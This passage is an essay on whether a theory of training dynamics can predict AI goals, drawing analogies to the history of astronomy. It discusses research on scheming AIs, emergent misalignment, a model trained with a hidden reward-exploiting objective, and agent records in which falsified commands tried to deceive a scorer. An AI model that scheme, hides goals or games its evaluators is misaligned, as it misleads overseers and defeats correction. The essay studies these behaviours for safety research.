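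They point out that researchers already know the equations of motion. In its simplest form, each training step follows the rule

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × gradient of the loss

The loss measures the network's error, its gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the step size. Newton had to infer his law from the planets' motions, whereas AI researchers know the training rule exactly and can record every step. But they usually cannot work out where training will lead, because so many parameters interact.

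### From counting goals to measuring them

The simplest argument about training dynamics is that training keeps whatever produces behaviour that scores well. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses this principle to compare theories of AI motivation, and notes that the rival theories are all justified in the same way, by the claim that an AI with the proposed motives would score well. The principle can therefore rule out motives that lead to low scores, but it can't by itself rank motives that lead to equal scores. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives.

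In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered two ways to rank hypotheses about AI goals. He defines a schemer as an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to the counting argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because many more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would match what its developers intended. According to the simplicity argument, training may favour schemers because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith treated both arguments cautiously, and put the chance of scheming at roughly 25 per cent for capable, goal-directed AIs trained by ordinary methods.

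Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the counting argument's reasoning would also predict, wrongly, that trained networks fail on new examples. Far more possible networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than learn the general pattern, yet trained networks often learn the pattern. Belrose and Pope were right that a count alone is worthless, since training does not select goals at random. But their reply doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. To settle that, someone has to measure which goals training tends to produce.

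Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to measure the simplicity of a solution. Around any solution there is a region of parameters that work almost as well. The "local learning coefficient", *λ*, measures how quickly this region shrinks as less extra error is permitted. Halving the permitted extra error divides the region's volume by about 2 to the power *λ*. A low *λ* means that many small changes to the parameters do little harm, and such a solution is simple in the theory's sense.

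For an ideal statistical learner that has seen *n* examples, the theory compares solutions A and B as follows, leaving out smaller terms:

log(odds of A over B) = *n* × (loss of B − loss of A) + (*λ* of B − *λ* of A) × log *n*

If the losses are equal, as they are when both solutions fit the training data perfectly, only the second term remains. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2 in *λ*, the odds are then 1,000², or a million to one, in favour of the simpler solution.

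In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this formula to warn that training could produce the wrong goal for a long time even if the data specify the right one exactly. Let A be a simple solution with the wrong goal and B a complex one with the intended goal. Suppose A's loss is higher by 0.001 and its *λ* is lower by 10 (figures chosen only for illustration). The formula then favors A until *n* ÷ ln *n* reaches 10 ÷ 0.001 = 10,000, which takes about 117,000 examples.

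The formula describes an ideal learner, however, and ordinary training may not follow it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one small experiment in which networks first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex, more accurate one, which fits the formula. That is encouraging, but it does not show that large AI systems train the same way.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

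In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the theory in a controlled case where two hypotheses fit the training data equally well. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training data left out sequences like )( , which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets.

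Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected *λ* for the two rules. They then added more examples of the kinds that should make one rule more complex than the other. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added examples, so a network could fit the new data with either rule. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the sequences they had left out. On this test, a network that checks the nesting gets a score close to 1, and one that only counts gets a score close to 0.

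| Training data | Intended effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted. It raised *λ* for the nesting rule and barely changed it for the counting rule, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second change also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making nesting simpler rather than by making counting more complex, as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory that describes very small changes.

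This is the closest any of these experiments comes to what Newton did, because a measured quantity helped predict which of two equally successful solutions training would produce. But Wang and Murfet already had examples of both solutions and a test to tell them apart. Nobody has a comparable pair of large AI systems, one known to be honest and the other known to be scheming.

### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

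A tie of this kind also arises in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The puzzle is why the model changed so broadly, since it could also have fitted the new data by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before.

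Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that earlier work on training dynamics by Soligo and colleagues found general misbehaviour to be a much easier solution for training to reach than narrow misbehaviour, by measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around it by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell across runs. They looked for a run that learned the bad advice at least as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. This fits the earlier result, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

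Before fine-tuning, they also recorded the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a question. These accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well it answered different questions after fine-tuning, so the original model partly determines where the damage appears. But the researchers used scores from the fine-tuned models to work out which activations mattered, so this is not yet a prediction in Newton's sense.

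Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. It appeared after the model had almost finished learning the intended task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. If general misbehaviour is the easier solution, we need to explain why it appears so late. Zhang and colleagues found that misbehaviour usually grows as the loss on the training data falls, which fits this timing but does not explain it.

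*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misbehaviour in an artificial set of tasks spread further from tasks the original model had learned well, which may be a general pattern. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the change in behaviour as a shift in the model's underlying character.

Followers of Copernicus and Tycho agreed about where Mars was, but researchers studying misalignment dispute even the measurements. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this result was largely due to the length of the example answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured amount of misalignment also changes substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold, and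 that the cause of the broad change "remains contested".

### Looking inside the network

Direct observation has had some success. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using readings of the model's internal activity, its training data and tests of its behaviour. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The exercise shows that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but the researchers had planted the objective, and nobody knows whether a goal that arose by accident would be as easy to find.

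Results from 2026 are mixed. Wang and Murfet report that their kind of measurement found groups of text patterns in one small language model, and that half of these groups matched features a different method had found in a larger model. This agreement is useful because two unrelated methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, but patterns in text are very different from goals. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable sign inside the model.

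*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that many readings of a model's internals depend on subjective definitions. To find a "persona vector", for example, researchers instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. If the model's activations later move in the direction of that vector, this shows that the model has become more like one told to be evil, but not what it is trying to achieve.

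We will therefore also need a theory to interpret readings of an AI's internals, just as Bradley needed the finite speed of light to explain the movement of Gamma Draconis.

### What a convincing theory would have to do

A theory of training should use few adjustable values, as Newton's theory of gravity did. Researchers who choose a new measure of simplicity for each experiment are doing what Kepler did when he assigned each planet the density his law required.

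Researchers should also be able to measure the theory's main quantities in more than one way, as astronomers could with the strength of the Sun's pull. For instance, an estimate of *λ* from the region around a solution should agree with how often new training runs reach that solution. Wang and Murfet's experiment is a first step toward this kind of check.

Finally, the theory should predict the results of new training runs. For CoinRun, it should let researchers calculate how many levels need a randomly placed coin before the agent learns to seek the coin, which Langosco and colleagues had to find out by experiment.

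Some people doubt that developers need such a theory, since trial and error has produced today's AI systems and a little variety in the data fixed CoinRun. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures rose, fatal accidents showed that they needed to understand heat better. This answer is reasonable, because varying the data works only when developers know what to vary. But it does not show that a sufficient theory is possible, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit is uncertain.

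### Where the comparison with astronomy fails

The Earth either circles the barycentre in an inertial frame or it does not, but a network may have no single goal to discover, much as the motions in Tycho's diagram have no single centre. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. Fine-tuned language models also misbehave on some questions but not others.

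Astronomers also studied the same few planets for centuries, while developers replace their models every few months. A result for one model may not hold for the next, judging by the 2 out of 12 in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. On the other hand, researchers can train a small network 100 times with different data, while Newton had only one solar system to observe.

No general law yet connects an AI's training to its goals. Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework exists even for simplified networks that keep the full nonlinear behaviour of real ones, and the theory they describe mostly concerns overall statistics such as error. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because an agent's actions help determine the data it learns from next.

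The last difference is that an AI system can interfere with the evidence. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents' records it examined contained falsified commands, all of which appeared to be small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. An AI that behaves well only to avoid retraining would have a reason to pass any test it recognised, so passing more tests of that kind would not count against the hypothesis that this is its motive.
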